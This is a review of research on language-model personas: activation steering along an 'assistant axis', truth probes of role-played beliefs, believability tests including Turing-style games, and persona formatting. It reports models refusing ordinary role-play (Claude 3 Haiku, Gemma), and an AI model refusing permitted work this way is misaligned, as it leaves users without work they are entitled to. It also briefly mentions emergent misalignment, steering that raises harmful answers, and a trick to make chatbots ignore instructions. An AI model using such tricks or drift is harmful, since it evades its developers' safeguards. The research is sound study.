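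Such a list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Lu and colleagues found that the main way in which the points differed was much the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and leviathans lay towards one end, and reviewers, evaluators and consultants towards the other, with the default assistant close to the edge. To measure this difference directly, they calculated:

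assistant axis = average activations as the default assistant − average activations across the roles

They then pushed models along this axis by adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model wrote. One test used 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which models usually play while still describing themselves as an AI. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it named the laboratory that had developed it. After a push away from the assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. A stronger push did not make the economist more convincing, and it led Qwen's debugger to talk of praying "to the god of the code". Llama and Gemma moved into mystical, poetic prose whatever the role.

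The axis therefore seems to measure how far the model has moved from the assistant much more than which character it is playing. An angel and a demon are at similar distances from it, but the demon gives more harmful answers. A developer could not make a model play Darwin just by pushing it away from the assistant.

Pushing activations the other way made models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt assigned them a villainous role. Lu and colleagues also tried a gentler method that acts only when activations fall below a set point on the axis. It cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of ability. It probably also restricts some harmless characters.

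Models stayed near the assistant end of the axis in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away from it when users described emotional problems or asked the models about their own nature. The latest user message predicted a model's position on the axis fairly well, but not how far the model had moved since its previous answer. These results are another reason to doubt that drift depends only on the length of the conversation.

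The default assistant seems to build partly on what a model learned before post-training. When Lu and colleagues applied the axis to models that had not been through post-training, the models described themselves more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. The assistant is also less distinct in some languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that the equivalent direction was about half as strong in languages with little training text as in major ones, and less similar to the English direction.

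### Whether the character's beliefs go deeper

A model playing Darwin may assert that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. Sturgeon and colleagues asked whether the model also represents this claim internally as true. They tested 15 personas, ten of them historical figures and five general types from particular eras, on Llama 3.3 70B and repeated some of the tests on the smaller Qwen 3 8B.

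They used a truth probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell true statements from false ones using only the model's activations, and trained it on 800 of each. They then compared false statements that the character would have believed, such as the one about the aether, with false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Both kinds are false today, so a difference between them should come from the persona.

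Fine-tuning Llama on a character raised the score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Statements that were true both in the character's time and now scored 0.86. Prompting also favoured the character's false beliefs slightly over other false statements, but did not raise their scores into the range of true statements.

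A second test gave similar results. The researchers wrote one of these beliefs into the model's side of the conversation, then objected that many experts disagreed. The fine-tuned Llama defended 14% of the character's false beliefs, compared with 65% of the true ones, and it often gave up the belief while staying in character.

Open Character Training, a more intensive method, had a larger effect. It teaches a model to follow a written description of the character's voice and outlook, then trains it on self-descriptions in that character. After this training, Llama defended 62% of the false beliefs and denied modern truths more often, and the false beliefs' probe scores rose by 0.12. The largest internal change came from fine-tuning on bad medical advice, which had nothing to do with historical characters. Such fine-tuning can make a model behave badly in many other areas, an effect called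 emergent misalignment. In Llama, it raised the probe scores of false statements that denied or excused historical atrocities by 0.28.

Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their truth probe may partly detect how plausible or likely a statement sounds. Consistent with this, the character's false beliefs scored well above the average false statement even before fine-tuning. But the probe and the challenge test agree, which makes the result more convincing than it would be with either test alone.

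In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much larger change. They gave Gemma 3 27B the text of conversations in which a model discusses its own consciousness or makes claims about chakras, the energy centres of some spiritual traditions. A probe for factual answers then reversed on questions about the conversation's topic, rating false answers as more factual than true ones, but stayed roughly stable on general science questions. The probe changed much less when the text was a science-fiction story.

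The two studies are compatible if the way a model internally marks statements as true depends on the role it has just been playing. A system prompt assigns a role, whereas in a long conversation the model has apparently spoken from that role for many turns. Lampinen and colleagues favour this explanation over a change in the model's beliefs, because the probe's readings swung back and forth when the model played both sides of an argument. These swings also make the probe hard to trust in long role-plays, since the same reading may mean different things at different points.

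### The story around the persona

An agent's behavior may depend more on its surroundings than on its persona. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, built three text games with the same rules but different stories, in which the agent investigates a disease outbreak, a computer fault or a diamond theft. Each game has four stages and lets the agent read documents, talk to characters, run tests and move around. The researchers gave three models ten personas based on styles of learning, such as "methodical and thorough", and ran 1,890 sessions.

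The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in how much agents read, talked and tested as the persona did. Agents talked most in the disease game, read most in the computer game and ran the most tests in the detective game. These habits often didn't help. In two of the three models, agents that talked more in the disease game were less likely to solve it.

Within a single game, success rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona. But a classifier trained to recognise the personas in one game identified them in another 10.4% of the time, about the same as the 10% expected from guessing. Personas carried over better if their wording pointed to an available action. One persona preferred learning through "conversation and discussion". When the researchers replaced that wording with abstract phrases such as "dialogic sense-making", a measure of the persona's consistency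 across games fell from 0.22 to 0.01.

The ratio of 5 to 31 depends on which personas and stories the researchers chose. The ten learning styles used as personas are fairly similar to one another, and a pirate and a monk might have differed more. The stories also cast the agent as a student, a support engineer or a detective. These roles are personas too, so the study compares a described temperament with a setting and a job. It still gives the museum reason to expect its Darwin to behave differently as a tour guide than as a suspect in a murder mystery.

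### What it could mean to adopt a perspective

Saying that a model "adopts" Darwin's perspective could mean that it speaks as Darwin, stands by his beliefs when someone objects, or makes the choices he would make in a new situation. Prompting is usually enough to make a model speak as Darwin, at least for a while. Models rarely stand by his beliefs without intensive character training, and the game experiments suggest that whether they choose as he would depends heavily on the situation. It would therefore usually be more accurate to say that a prompted model "adopts a voice".

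Researchers also disagree about what happens to the assistant when another character speaks. On Marks and colleagues' account, Darwin takes the assistant's place. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) argue instead that the model adds the persona to the assistant. They studied Gemma 3 4B while it played a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog, using a tool that breaks activations into separate features, many of which a person can label. All four personas kept features typical of the assistant. One feature, which makes the model validate the user's feelings, was active in at least 99.5% of the samples for every persona. Characters in stories written by the model mostly lacked these assistant features.

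This comparison is imperfect because the personas were replying to a user's emotional messages, while the story characters had no user to comfort. The model is also small, although Danilov and colleagues confirmed the main findings on another small model. Their interpretation does explain why a persona often sounds like the assistant playing a part, and why the model easily goes back to sounding like the assistant when the persona weakens.

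Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, treat the persona as a layer over a broader set of assumptions about the world. They gave eight models a one-line identity and two questionnaires. "You are a philosopher" had no measurable effect on basic beliefs, such as whether the world is safe or worth exploring, but it shifted some more specific positions, for instance towards a spiritual view of reality. The identity of a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes shifted more positions, notably moral and social ones. These results support the idea of layers, but a model's questionnaire answers can change while the way it internally marks statements as true barely changes.

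## How believability is measured

An agent that takes on only a character's voice can still convince the people who talk to it. Animators rely on a similar effect, since audiences care what happens to a drawn character even though a drawing has no beliefs. In the early 1990s, the computer scientist Joseph Bates and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tried to create computer characters that people would care about in the same way. Their Oz project was meant to let people take part in stories, so it needed characters that could respond to whatever a visitor did.

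*The Role of Emotion in Believable Agents* (Bates, 1994) took its standard for believability from animation, where a believable character gives an "illusion of life" that lets the audience suspend disbelief. *Believable Agents* (Loyall, 1997), a doctoral thesis that Bates supervised, added that the character must convincingly portray the personality the audience expects or comes to expect.

A believable character in this sense doesn't have to be realistic or intelligent. Loyall quotes two Disney animators who thought that nobody would have believed in the deer in *Bambi* if the studio had drawn them realistically, because real deer have so little potential for acting. The Flying Carpet in *Aladdin* has a definite personality but no face or limbs. Elmer Fudd, the hunter who never catches Bugs Bunny, would be less believable if he were smarter.

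Loyall's requirements for a believable character include personality, emotion, motives of its own, change, social relationships and consistent expression. In *Integrating Reactivity, Goals, and Emotion in a Broad Agent*, Bates, Loyall and Reilly wanted agents with a broad range of abilities, even if each was shallow. Another Oz project paper, *Building Emotional Characters for Interactive Drama*, predicts that characters without emotion will seem "flat". A chef persona that says fresh vegetables are important to a chef is flat in this way.

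More recent work with language models supports the emphasis on motives. In *Talk with Hybrid Agents*, Sun (2024) built several chatbots for games and online communities and concluded that, to be believable, they had to seem autonomous as well as consistent and friendly. Seeming autonomous included being able to disobey. This is difficult for developers because post-training mostly rewards models for following instructions.

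### Questionnaires

The most direct way to measure believability is to ask the audience. Researchers have participants chat with a character or read what it says, then rate how much they agree with statements about it, often on a scale from 1 to 7. For a chef character, the statements may cover consistency (what she said fitted together), relatability (I could identify with her), believability (she seemed like a real chef) and stereotypicality (she was a cliché). The researchers then average each character's ratings and compare characters, or versions of the same one.

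It makes sense to ask about these qualities separately. "Believable" alone is ambiguous, since one participant may take it to mean that a human could have written the text and another that the chef's claims are true. A murderer in a novel can be believable without being relatable. The chef who buys leeks at Les Halles on her grandfather's bicycle might get high ratings for both believability and stereotypicality, and a researcher who asked only about believability would miss that readers accepted her partly because she was a cliché. Combining all the ratings into one total would be a mistake for the same reason.

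Consistency as rated on a questionnaire also differs from persona consistency. Participants often haven't seen the description the model received, so they can only judge whether the character's statements fit one another. A chef who talks sensibly about her restaurant in Lyon will seem consistent to them even if the restaurant in the description is in Paris.

Average ratings can hide the moment when a character fails. *Greasing the wheels*, a discussion of believable interaction, warns that one unbelievable action in ten is often enough to break the illusion. If participants rated nine of a character's replies 7 and the tenth 1, the average would still be 6.4. Researchers could also ask participants to mark when they stopped believing in the character.

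### Model judges

Questionnaires take time and money, so researchers often have another language model do the scoring. Samuel, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *PersonaGym*, tested ten models on 200 personas and 10,000 questions this way. They scored the answers on five criteria:

- expected action: whether the character does what one would expect in the situation
- action justification: whether it explains its actions in a way that fits the persona
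- linguistic habits: whether its vocabulary, tone and style suit the persona
- persona consistency: whether it keeps to the facts of the persona when asked about them directly
- toxicity control: whether it avoids offensive answers to provocative questions

For each persona, GPT-4o chose suitable settings from a list of 150 and wrote questions for each criterion. The model under test answered in character. A model also wrote a sample answer for each score from 1 to 5 for comparison. Two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, then scored the real answer separately, and the researchers averaged their scores.

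One persona is a 26-year-old barista from Mexico City who is writing her first novel. The agent playing her is asked how she chooses books and makes notes at a library study session. It answers that it would look in the fiction section for novels with similar themes and strong characters, and for books on the culture and history it wants to include. The answer is scored on expected action. In the sample answer for a score of 1, she picks books at random. For a 3, she browses fiction by authors she admires and notes interesting plot points. For a 5, she chooses books that fit her novel's themes and takes detailed notes on narrative technique.

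The agent's choice of books is close to the sample for a 5, but it says nothing about how it would make notes, which was half of the question. A score of 4 therefore seems fair. If one judge gave it 4 and the other 3, the result would be 3.5. The overall PersonaScore, as *PsyAgent* (2026) sets out, is the plain average of the five criteria:

PersonaScore = (expected action + action justification + linguistic habits + persona consistency + toxicity control) / 5

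Toxicity control fits badly in this average. Claude 3 Haiku refused to play its persona far more often than any other model, often on the grounds that it was an AI. It scored only 2.47 for action justification and 3.47 for persona consistency, but 4.94 for toxicity control, because a refusal is rarely offensive. Its PersonaScore was 3.64, but would have been about 3.3 without toxicity control. The criterion also works against believability when the persona is rude.

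The barista's answer is also generic, which the expected-action score doesn't capture. Nothing in it suggests Mexico City or a coffee shop, and almost any novelist could have given it. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) shows how common this is. Its agents played computer users with detailed profiles, and a model judge checked their messages against 11 parts of each profile. The judge found a contradiction in only 11% of cases, but the agents clearly expressed just 15% of the profile on average. A judge that looks only for contradictions would therefore give high marks to agents that show little of their persona.

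### Whether the judges agree with people

Samuel and colleagues had five people score 1,500 of the answers with the same rubric. They compared the scores using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the answers in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation for the overall score averaged 0.75, which is fairly high. For individual criteria it ranged from 0.40, for the persona consistency of Llama 2 70B, to 0.85.

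These figures come from GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models, so they are weak evidence of how well the judges can rank today's much better role-players. GPT-4.1 and the far smaller Llama 3 8B both had a PersonaScore of 4.49. Samuel and colleagues conclude that larger models are not necessarily better at playing personas. That may be right, but the judges may also be unable to tell a good performance from a very good one. The scores changed little when the researchers used other models to write questions and judge. This shows that the models agree with one another, but they could be making the same mistakes.

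A correlation also doesn't show whether a judge's scores are too high or too low overall. If a model gave every answer two points more than people did, the correlation would still be perfect. Model judges gave a similarly inflated score to GPT-3.5 when it played a 22-year-old writer from London describing a favourite painting to a friend. GPT-3.5 called the painting "absolutely captivating" and praised its colours and brushstrokes. The judges gave this answer 4.5 for linguistic habits, while people gave it 2.0 because it had no trace of London and lacked the sophistication expected of a writer. Of the three answers to this question, people preferred the one that began "Hey there, mate!", but the judges ranked it last.

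Agreement between automated judges and human raters doesn't always mean a score is right. Both gave their highest score, 4.5, to an answer in which an Australian environmental lawyer in court opened with "G'day, Your Honor". An Australian lawyer would be unlikely to greet a judge that way. The raters had good English and broad general knowledge, but only Australians, ideally lawyers, could show whether the character was believable to people who know such lawyers. A question about how stereotypical the answer was might also have caught the problem.

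Even an accurate PersonaScore would measure only how well an agent presents its persona. *Beyond Recall* (2026) points out that an agent can keep up someone's voice without predicting that person's decisions.

### Judging a whole scene

PersonaGym scores separate answers, but a character in a story also has to respond to other characters. *CoSER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with scenes from 771 well-known books. The test adapts a principle of the Russian theatre director Konstantin Stanislavski, who trained actors to perform within specified circumstances. The model receives the setting and the characters' profiles and motives, then plays each character in turn. The characters cannot see one another's private thoughts.

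Model judges then compare the new scene with the original dialogue. As *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) describes, they list flaws in storyline consistency, anthropomorphism (how human the characters seem), character fidelity and storyline quality, and rate the severity of each flaw from 1 to 5. Here "fidelity" means matching a character in a book, not a real person.

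In an example from *ACTOR* (2026), two characters are supposed to discuss the design of a dome. A small Qwen model had one of them, Tommaso, address himself by name. Both characters then declared their shared purpose and described almost the same handshake instead of talking about the dome. A judge could count Tommaso's use of his own name against anthropomorphism and the repeated handshake against storyline quality. A model trained on CoSER's book scenes avoided the repetition and raised a question about the dome's shape, though the conversation soon turned into general reassurance.

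Listing flaws makes it easier to see why a scene scored badly, and the original dialogue gives the judge facts about the characters that it may otherwise lack. But a good scene can differ from the one in the book, and a judge that has the original may count the difference as a flaw. A dull scene may also lose few points because it contains little that is clearly wrong.

Wang and colleagues note that model judges can also be swayed by an answer's length (length bias) or its place in a comparison (position bias). For example, a chef who answers a question about her vegetables with "They come on a van" could lose to one who answers in three paragraphs, although most people would find the short answer more natural. Researchers can reduce position bias by having the judge compare each pair of answers once in each order.

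Questions with fixed answers are another way to avoid these biases. In LifeChoice, a model reads about a literary character facing a decision and must pick the option the character chose in the book. The larger CoSER model got 93% right. However, a model that remembers the plot could answer correctly without understanding the character.

### Hiding the character's name

The same objection applies to any test with famous characters. A model asked to play Harry Potter has been trained on a lot of text about him, so its performance may be a poor guide to how well it would play someone it knows only from a description. Peng and Chen tested this in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (SIGDIAL, a dialogue conference, 2026) by replacing the character's name in the prompt with a placeholder, then putting the name back before scoring the answers.

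They used CharacterEval, a Chinese test with 77 characters, in which a specially trained model scores answers from 1 to 5. These are the average scores for how well the answers matched the character:

| Model | With the name | Without the name |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.251 | 3.229 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.907 | 2.913 |
| GPT-4o | 2.884 | 2.792 |

Only GPT-4o's drop was statistically significant. It came largely from the score for how well the character's behaviour fitted the persona, which fell from 2.839 to 2.607. On a second test, RoleAgentBench, GPT-4o mini compared pairs of answers in both orders and chose the answer written with the name more often than the one written without it.

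Peng and Chen conclude that anonymous tests are fairer, which seems right, but the effect on CharacterEval was small. They may have underestimated it because they hid only the name of the character being played, so a prompt could still give the character away by listing friends such as Ron and Hermione. The experiment also cannot show whether a famous name influences the judge, since the judge saw the real name in both conditions. Testing that would require giving the judge the same answers with and without the name.

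Adding a personality type to the prompt can make up for a missing character name. Peng and Chen had each model take a personality test as the anonymous character, then added the resulting type to the prompt. On the characters in this comparison, GPT-4o's score rose from 2.801 to 2.975, more than it had fallen when the name was removed. Llama's score hardly changed.

### Imitation tests

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this game with 284 people, some of them psychology students and the others recruited online. An interrogator chatted with a human and an AI side by side for five minutes, then chose which one was the human. Over 1,023 games, they calculated each AI's win rate:

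win rate = games in which the interrogator chose the AI as the human / games the AI played

If interrogators could only guess, the win rate would be 50%. Some models received only background information and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

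| AI | Win rate with students | Win rate with online participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

Across both groups, interrogators took GPT-4.5 with the persona for the human in 73% of games, more often than they chose the real person. Without the persona, its win rate was 36%. That is a large difference, but Jones and Bergen had picked the persona because it did best in a trial of five prompts. GPT-4o never received the persona, so its overall win rate of 21% should be compared with GPT-4.5's 36%, not the 73%.

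The interrogators' methods help explain the result. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. To justify their verdicts, they most often cited style, such as a typo, or how smoothly the conversation went. In one game, an interrogator picked ELIZA as the human because the real person seemed too hostile. Interrogators were most accurate when they said something bizarre or tried a known trick for making chatbots ignore their instructions.

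The 73% figure is strong evidence that GPT-4.5 could pass for a person in a short chat, but weaker evidence of believability as Loyall defined it, because the interrogators did not know which persona the model had been given. If the model had claimed to be a sociable retired plumber, it would have broken character but might still have been judged human.

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. Players who met a bot recognised it 60% of the time. Imitating a particular person is harder, since friends notice mistakes that strangers miss. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people tried to tell human group discussions from simulated ones. This was harder when Llama 3 70B had written the simulation than when GPT-4o had, and longer discussions were not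 significantly easier to identify.

Models have also acted as the interrogator, with poor results so far. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people correctly classified 73% of spoken dialogues as human or machine. Nine AI models averaged 45%, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%. Several labelled most dialogues as human. Models may do better with text, and *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) tests this with 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's experiment. Until models do better, their scores for how human a character seems need checking against people's ratings.

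### When the measures disagree

Chaoran Chen and colleagues say that researchers in this field choose measures inconsistently and often arbitrarily. The choice matters because the same answer can do well on one measure and badly on another. PersonaGym's judges gave a 4.5 to the London writer's answer calling a painting "absolutely captivating", but in an imitation test such polished praise would probably reveal that a model wrote it.

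Suppose the writer had replied, "honestly i was there for the free wine lol. there was a big blue one i liked". An interrogator would probably think a human wrote this. A model judge would probably give it a low score for linguistic habits, because it doesn't sound like a writer describing art. On a questionnaire, the rating would depend on how the reader expects writers to talk. Someone who knows young writers in London might find it the most believable answer of all.

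An agent that played Elmer Fudd perfectly could get top marks for believability on a questionnaire but lose every round of Turing's imitation game, because nobody would mistake the character for an ordinary person typing messages.

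## How the wording and layout of a persona change the result

The wording and layout of a written persona, or persona format, could change what a language model says when playing it. For example, a prompt for a Hispanic woman called Ms. Garcia can say "You are a Hispanic woman", give only her name, or list her race and gender as on a form. These versions describe nearly the same person, but the model may respond to them differently because it continues text, and each version resembles a different kind of text.

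Early evidence suggested that even irrelevant details of a prompt can affect a model's answers. Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, gave GPT-3.5 questionnaires about values after showing it unrelated material, such as a paragraph about jazz or a chat about chess. The values it expressed changed significantly in nearly every comparison. For example, GPT-3.5 scored lower on benevolence when the questions appeared inside C++ code instead of a chat. A persona is much more relevant to the answers than a paragraph about jazz, so its wording could easily matter too.

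### Nine ways to introduce Ms. Garcia

In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 papers that simulated people with language models. Thirty addressed the model directly, as in "You are a Hispanic woman", 14 described someone in the third person, and 4 wrote the persona as an interview. To signal identity, most papers used an explicit label, some used category names with values, and a few used a personal name from which the model had to infer the identity.

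Combining the three role formats with the three identity signals gives nine prompts. For Ms. Garcia they look like this:

| | Direct | Third person | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | "You are a person named Ms. Garcia." | "Think of a person named Ms. Garcia." | An interviewer asks for her name, and she gives it as Ms. Garcia. |
| Explicit label | "You are a Hispanic woman." | "Think of a Hispanic woman." | An interviewer asks whether she is a man, a woman or a nonbinary person, then asks about her race. She answers that she is a woman and that she is Hispanic. |
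| Structured field | "You are a person of race/ethnicity 'Hispanic' and gender 'female'." | "Think of a person of race/ethnicity 'Hispanic' and gender 'female'." | An interviewer asks for her gender and her race/ethnicity, listing the options for each. She chooses 'female' and 'Hispanic'. |

The task comes next. In the direct format, the model answers "How would you describe yourself?" In the third-person format, it says how Ms. Garcia would describe herself. In the interview format, the interviewer asks the question and the model supplies the next answer. This interview is invented to present one or two facts about Ms. Garcia, whereas other studies build an agent from a long conversation with a real person.

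Lutz and colleagues used 15 personas, combining three genders (man, woman and nonbinary) with five ethnic groups (White, Black, Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic). For the name prompts, they chose ten surnames per ethnic group and used Mr., Ms. or Mx. to signal gender. They tested two Llama 3 models, two OLMo 2 models and Gemma 3 27B. Each model wrote 100 self-descriptions and 100 social media bios per prompt. Each prompt also had a second version with slightly different wording, such as "Act as" instead of "You are". These changes mattered less than whether the prompt used a name or an interview.

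### Stereotypes in the self-descriptions

The researchers counted marked words, which a model uses significantly more often for one group than for a reference group. Their reference groups were White people and men. If "heritage" appeared in 40 of 100 self-descriptions by Hispanic women but in 3 of 100 by White women, it would probably count as a marked word for Hispanic women. They first removed anything the model had copied from the prompt, so "Hispanic" and "Garcia" did not count.

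The most frequent marked words for Hispanic women included "vibrant", "proud", "heritage" and "warm". Those for Black women included "strength", "resilience" and "ancestors". Even White men had some, including "outdoor", "stubble" and "beer".

A second measure, semantic diversity, shows how much the self-descriptions for one persona differ from each other. A program turns each self-description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculates the average distance between all pairs of lists. A hundred self-descriptions for Ms. Garcia would score lower if they all mentioned loving her grandmother's recipes than if they gave her different jobs and interests.

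Names and interviews both helped. Using a name instead of an explicit label reduced the number of marked words by about 4 to 19, depending on the model, and using an interview instead of the direct format reduced it by about 4 to 15. Names also increased semantic diversity in all five models, and interviews did so in three.

The format had its largest effect on the language of the responses. All the prompts were in English, but when they used the explicit label "Hispanic", OLMo 2 32B wrote 72% of its self-descriptions in another language in the direct format, 99% in the third-person format and none in the interview format. A real Hispanic person might well speak Spanish, but would be unlikely to answer an English question in it.

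Lutz and colleagues suggest that explicit labels bring out stereotypes because training text closely links those labels to statements about groups. This is plausible, since a phrase like "a Hispanic woman" often appears in writing about identity, whereas someone who states her race in an interview usually goes on to talk about something else. But the experiment measured only what the models wrote, so it cannot confirm this explanation.

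A model that ignored the persona would produce hardly any marked words, so a lower count is not always an improvement. This is a particular risk with names, which are a weaker signal of identity. The models sometimes incorrectly treated surnames common among Black Americans as French, and one described Mr. Jeanbaptiste as a history enthusiast from Paris. His self-description might avoid stereotypes about Black Americans only because the model was not portraying a Black American.

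The researchers also did not compare the texts with self-descriptions by real people. They assume that a model should not write different self-descriptions for people who differ only in race or gender. That is a reasonable rule against stereotyping, but following it does not show that a persona has become more faithful to the group.

The interview format also made models break character more often. Under some combinations of prompt and persona, Gemma refused or spoke as an AI in up to 100% of its self-descriptions, especially when interviewed as a nonbinary person. Both OLMo models and the larger Llama did so in at most 2.4%. The researchers removed these answers before measuring stereotypes, so Gemma's good results with interviews cover only the answers in which it stayed in character. They suspect that putting the persona in the user's message conflicted with the model's instructions to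 be an assistant. Moving the persona to the system prompt might help.

### Matching a group's answers

Lutz and colleagues also tested whether the personas gave the same opinions as real people. They took 100 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and used the eight personas for which the surveys had data. For each question, they compared the probability the model gave to each answer option with the share of real people in the persona's group who had chosen it.

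They measured the difference with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest amount of movement needed to turn one set of answers into the other, counting both how many answers move and how far.

Suppose a question has four options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Among real people, 10% choose the first option, 40% the second, 30% the third and 20% the fourth. The model always chooses the second. To make the people's answers match the model's, the 10% and the 30% each have to move one step, and the 20% have to move two:

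0.10 × 1 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 = 0.8 steps

The largest possible distance is three steps, so dividing by three gives about 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Now suppose another model knows nothing about these people and gives each option 25%. To match it, 15% of the people's answers have to move from the second option to the first, and 5% from the third to the fourth:

0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.2 steps

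That is about 0.07 on the same scale, so the model that gave the most common answer does much worse than uniform guessing. This measure makes sense if the goal is to reproduce the spread of opinion in a group, but it would be a poor test of whether a model can identify the most common answer.

The result also depends on how divided people are. If 90% of them chose the first option and 10% the second, a model that always chose the first would score 0.03, and uniform guessing would score 0.47.

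Llama 3.3 70B behaved much like the model that always picks the second option. In 88% of cases, it gave one answer a probability above 0.999. It was good at identifying a group's most common answer, but its average distance from the real answers was no better than the random baseline of 0.25. Gemma had the same problem.

OLMo 2 7B, the smallest model in the test, came closest to the survey. When the prompt used explicit labels or structured fields, the interview format reduced its distance from about 0.14 to 0.12. When the prompt used names, which had greatly reduced stereotypes, the distance stayed at about 0.14 in all three formats.

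A gain of 0.02 is modest, equivalent to moving 6% of the answers to a four-option question by one option. The interview format also helped three of the other models slightly, but had no significant effect on Llama 3.3 70B. Using OLMo 2 7B instead of Llama 3.3 70B made about six times as much difference as using an interview instead of a direct instruction. The researchers also kept the answer options in a fixed order, so a model's preference for a particular position could affect a difference this small.

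### Long profiles in two layouts

The Ms. Garcia persona gives the model at most two or three facts about her. In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested much longer personas, of about 600 words and around 150 separate facts each. They wrote profiles for 109 characters from films, television, animation and games, such as Sherlock Holmes's enemy Moriarty, and for 102 characters they invented with the help of language models. Every profile had the same 28 fields, including age, appearance, friends, goals and ways of expressing emotion.

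The researchers then had a model rewrite each profile as continuous prose with the same content, so they could compare the two layouts. They also compared known characters with invented ones, and moral characters with immoral ones. GPT-4o had labeled 106 characters as moral and 105 as immoral, and in a sample of 40 it agreed with human raters 90% of the time.

Five models played the characters on PersonaGym, which scores separate answers from 1 to 5, and on CoSER, which scores whole scenes. In these tests, average CoSER scores ranged from about 19 to 45. The differences were as follows:

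| Comparison | PersonaGym | CoSER |
|---|---|---|
| Fields or prose | At most 0.07 | At most 2.5, in either direction |
| Known or invented | At most 0.07 | Invented characters higher by 1.7 to 4.5 |
| Moral or immoral | Moral characters higher by 0.20 to 0.35 | Moral characters higher by 5.9 to 9.2 |

Layout had very little effect. Two models showed significant differences on CoSER, but one did better with fields and the other with prose. A developer with a detailed profile therefore has little reason to convert it from one layout to the other.

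Whether the character was already famous also seemed to matter little, though the evidence is less clear. Invented characters did better on CoSER with all five models, but the difference was significant only for DeepSeek-V3.2. When the researchers swapped names, ages and other personal details between similar known and invented characters, scores hardly changed. Peng and Chen similarly found that hiding a character's name usually had a small effect.

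### Why villains score lower

Immoral characters scored lower with every model on both tests. Part of the PersonaGym gap may come from its toxicity criterion, which lowers the scores of rude characters, but the gap also appears in CoSER, which has no such criterion. Human raters also gave immoral characters slightly lower scores, despite instructions not to reward or punish a character's morals, though only one person rated each sample.

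Jun and colleagues also rewrote characters to reverse their morals. CoSER scores fell by 20 to 22 points when moral characters were made immoral, but rose by only 2 to 3 points when immoral characters were made moral. These results support the view that morality affects the score, but they also suggest that rewriting a character lowers the score in itself. If rewriting lowers it equally in both directions, the change in morals accounts for a little over half of the drop.

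Changing only a character's goals or moral principles lowered scores by 12 to 15 points, while changing traits such as extraversion made little difference. A model therefore seems to portray an outgoing criminal's sociability more easily than the criminal's plans.

Post-training is one likely cause. The developers of OLMo 3.1 32B released copies of the model from several stages of post-training, so Jun and colleagues could test it at each one. In the first stage, the model learns to imitate example answers. In the second, it learns from pairs of answers in which people or other models have marked the one they prefer. In the third, it trains on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

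On CoSER, moral characters scored 4.3 points higher than immoral ones after the first stage, 7.6 points higher after the second, and 6.5 points higher after the third. (The paper gives the first gap as 4.5, but its averages differ by 4.3.)

These figures overstate the change a little, because the model also improved at role-play overall. In relative terms, immoral characters scored 22% lower than moral ones after the first stage, 30% lower after the second, and 24% lower after the third.

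The scores for how well characters matched their profiles are more convincing. For immoral characters, this score fell from 13.4 to 7.0 in the second stage and recovered only to 7.6 in the third. For moral characters, it rose slightly in the second stage, from 15.9 to 16.7. Training on preferred answers therefore seems to have made this model worse at playing immoral characters as written.

The evidence comes from one family of models, which the researchers did not test before the first stage. A gap already existed by then, so later training cannot be the whole explanation. Jun and colleagues point out that scenes full of manipulation and conflict may simply be harder to write. They also propose a text generation method that gives the immoral parts of a profile more influence, which narrowed the gap in the two models they tried.

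### Whether format matters only for thin personas

Changing the format had clear effects on Ms. Garcia in one study, but very little on characters like Moriarty in the other. One likely reason is that a short persona leaves many details unspecified. If the prompt says only that someone is a Hispanic woman, the model has to generate her job, interests and way of speaking, and the wording can influence what it generates. A 600-word profile already supplies most of these details. Jun and colleagues say that their results do not rule out an effect of format for shorter or poorer profiles.

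The studies also differ in what they changed. Jun and colleagues compared fields with prose, whereas the interview format changes who is speaking and what kind of text the model continues. In the other study, the closest match to Jun and colleagues' comparison is between "a Hispanic woman" and "a person of race/ethnicity 'Hispanic' and gender 'female'". Using fields instead of the plain label reduced marked words in all five models, by about 2 to 6, but had a significant effect on survey match in only one, where the distance fell by just 0.004. So even with a very short persona, layout seems to affect stereotypes much more than opinions.

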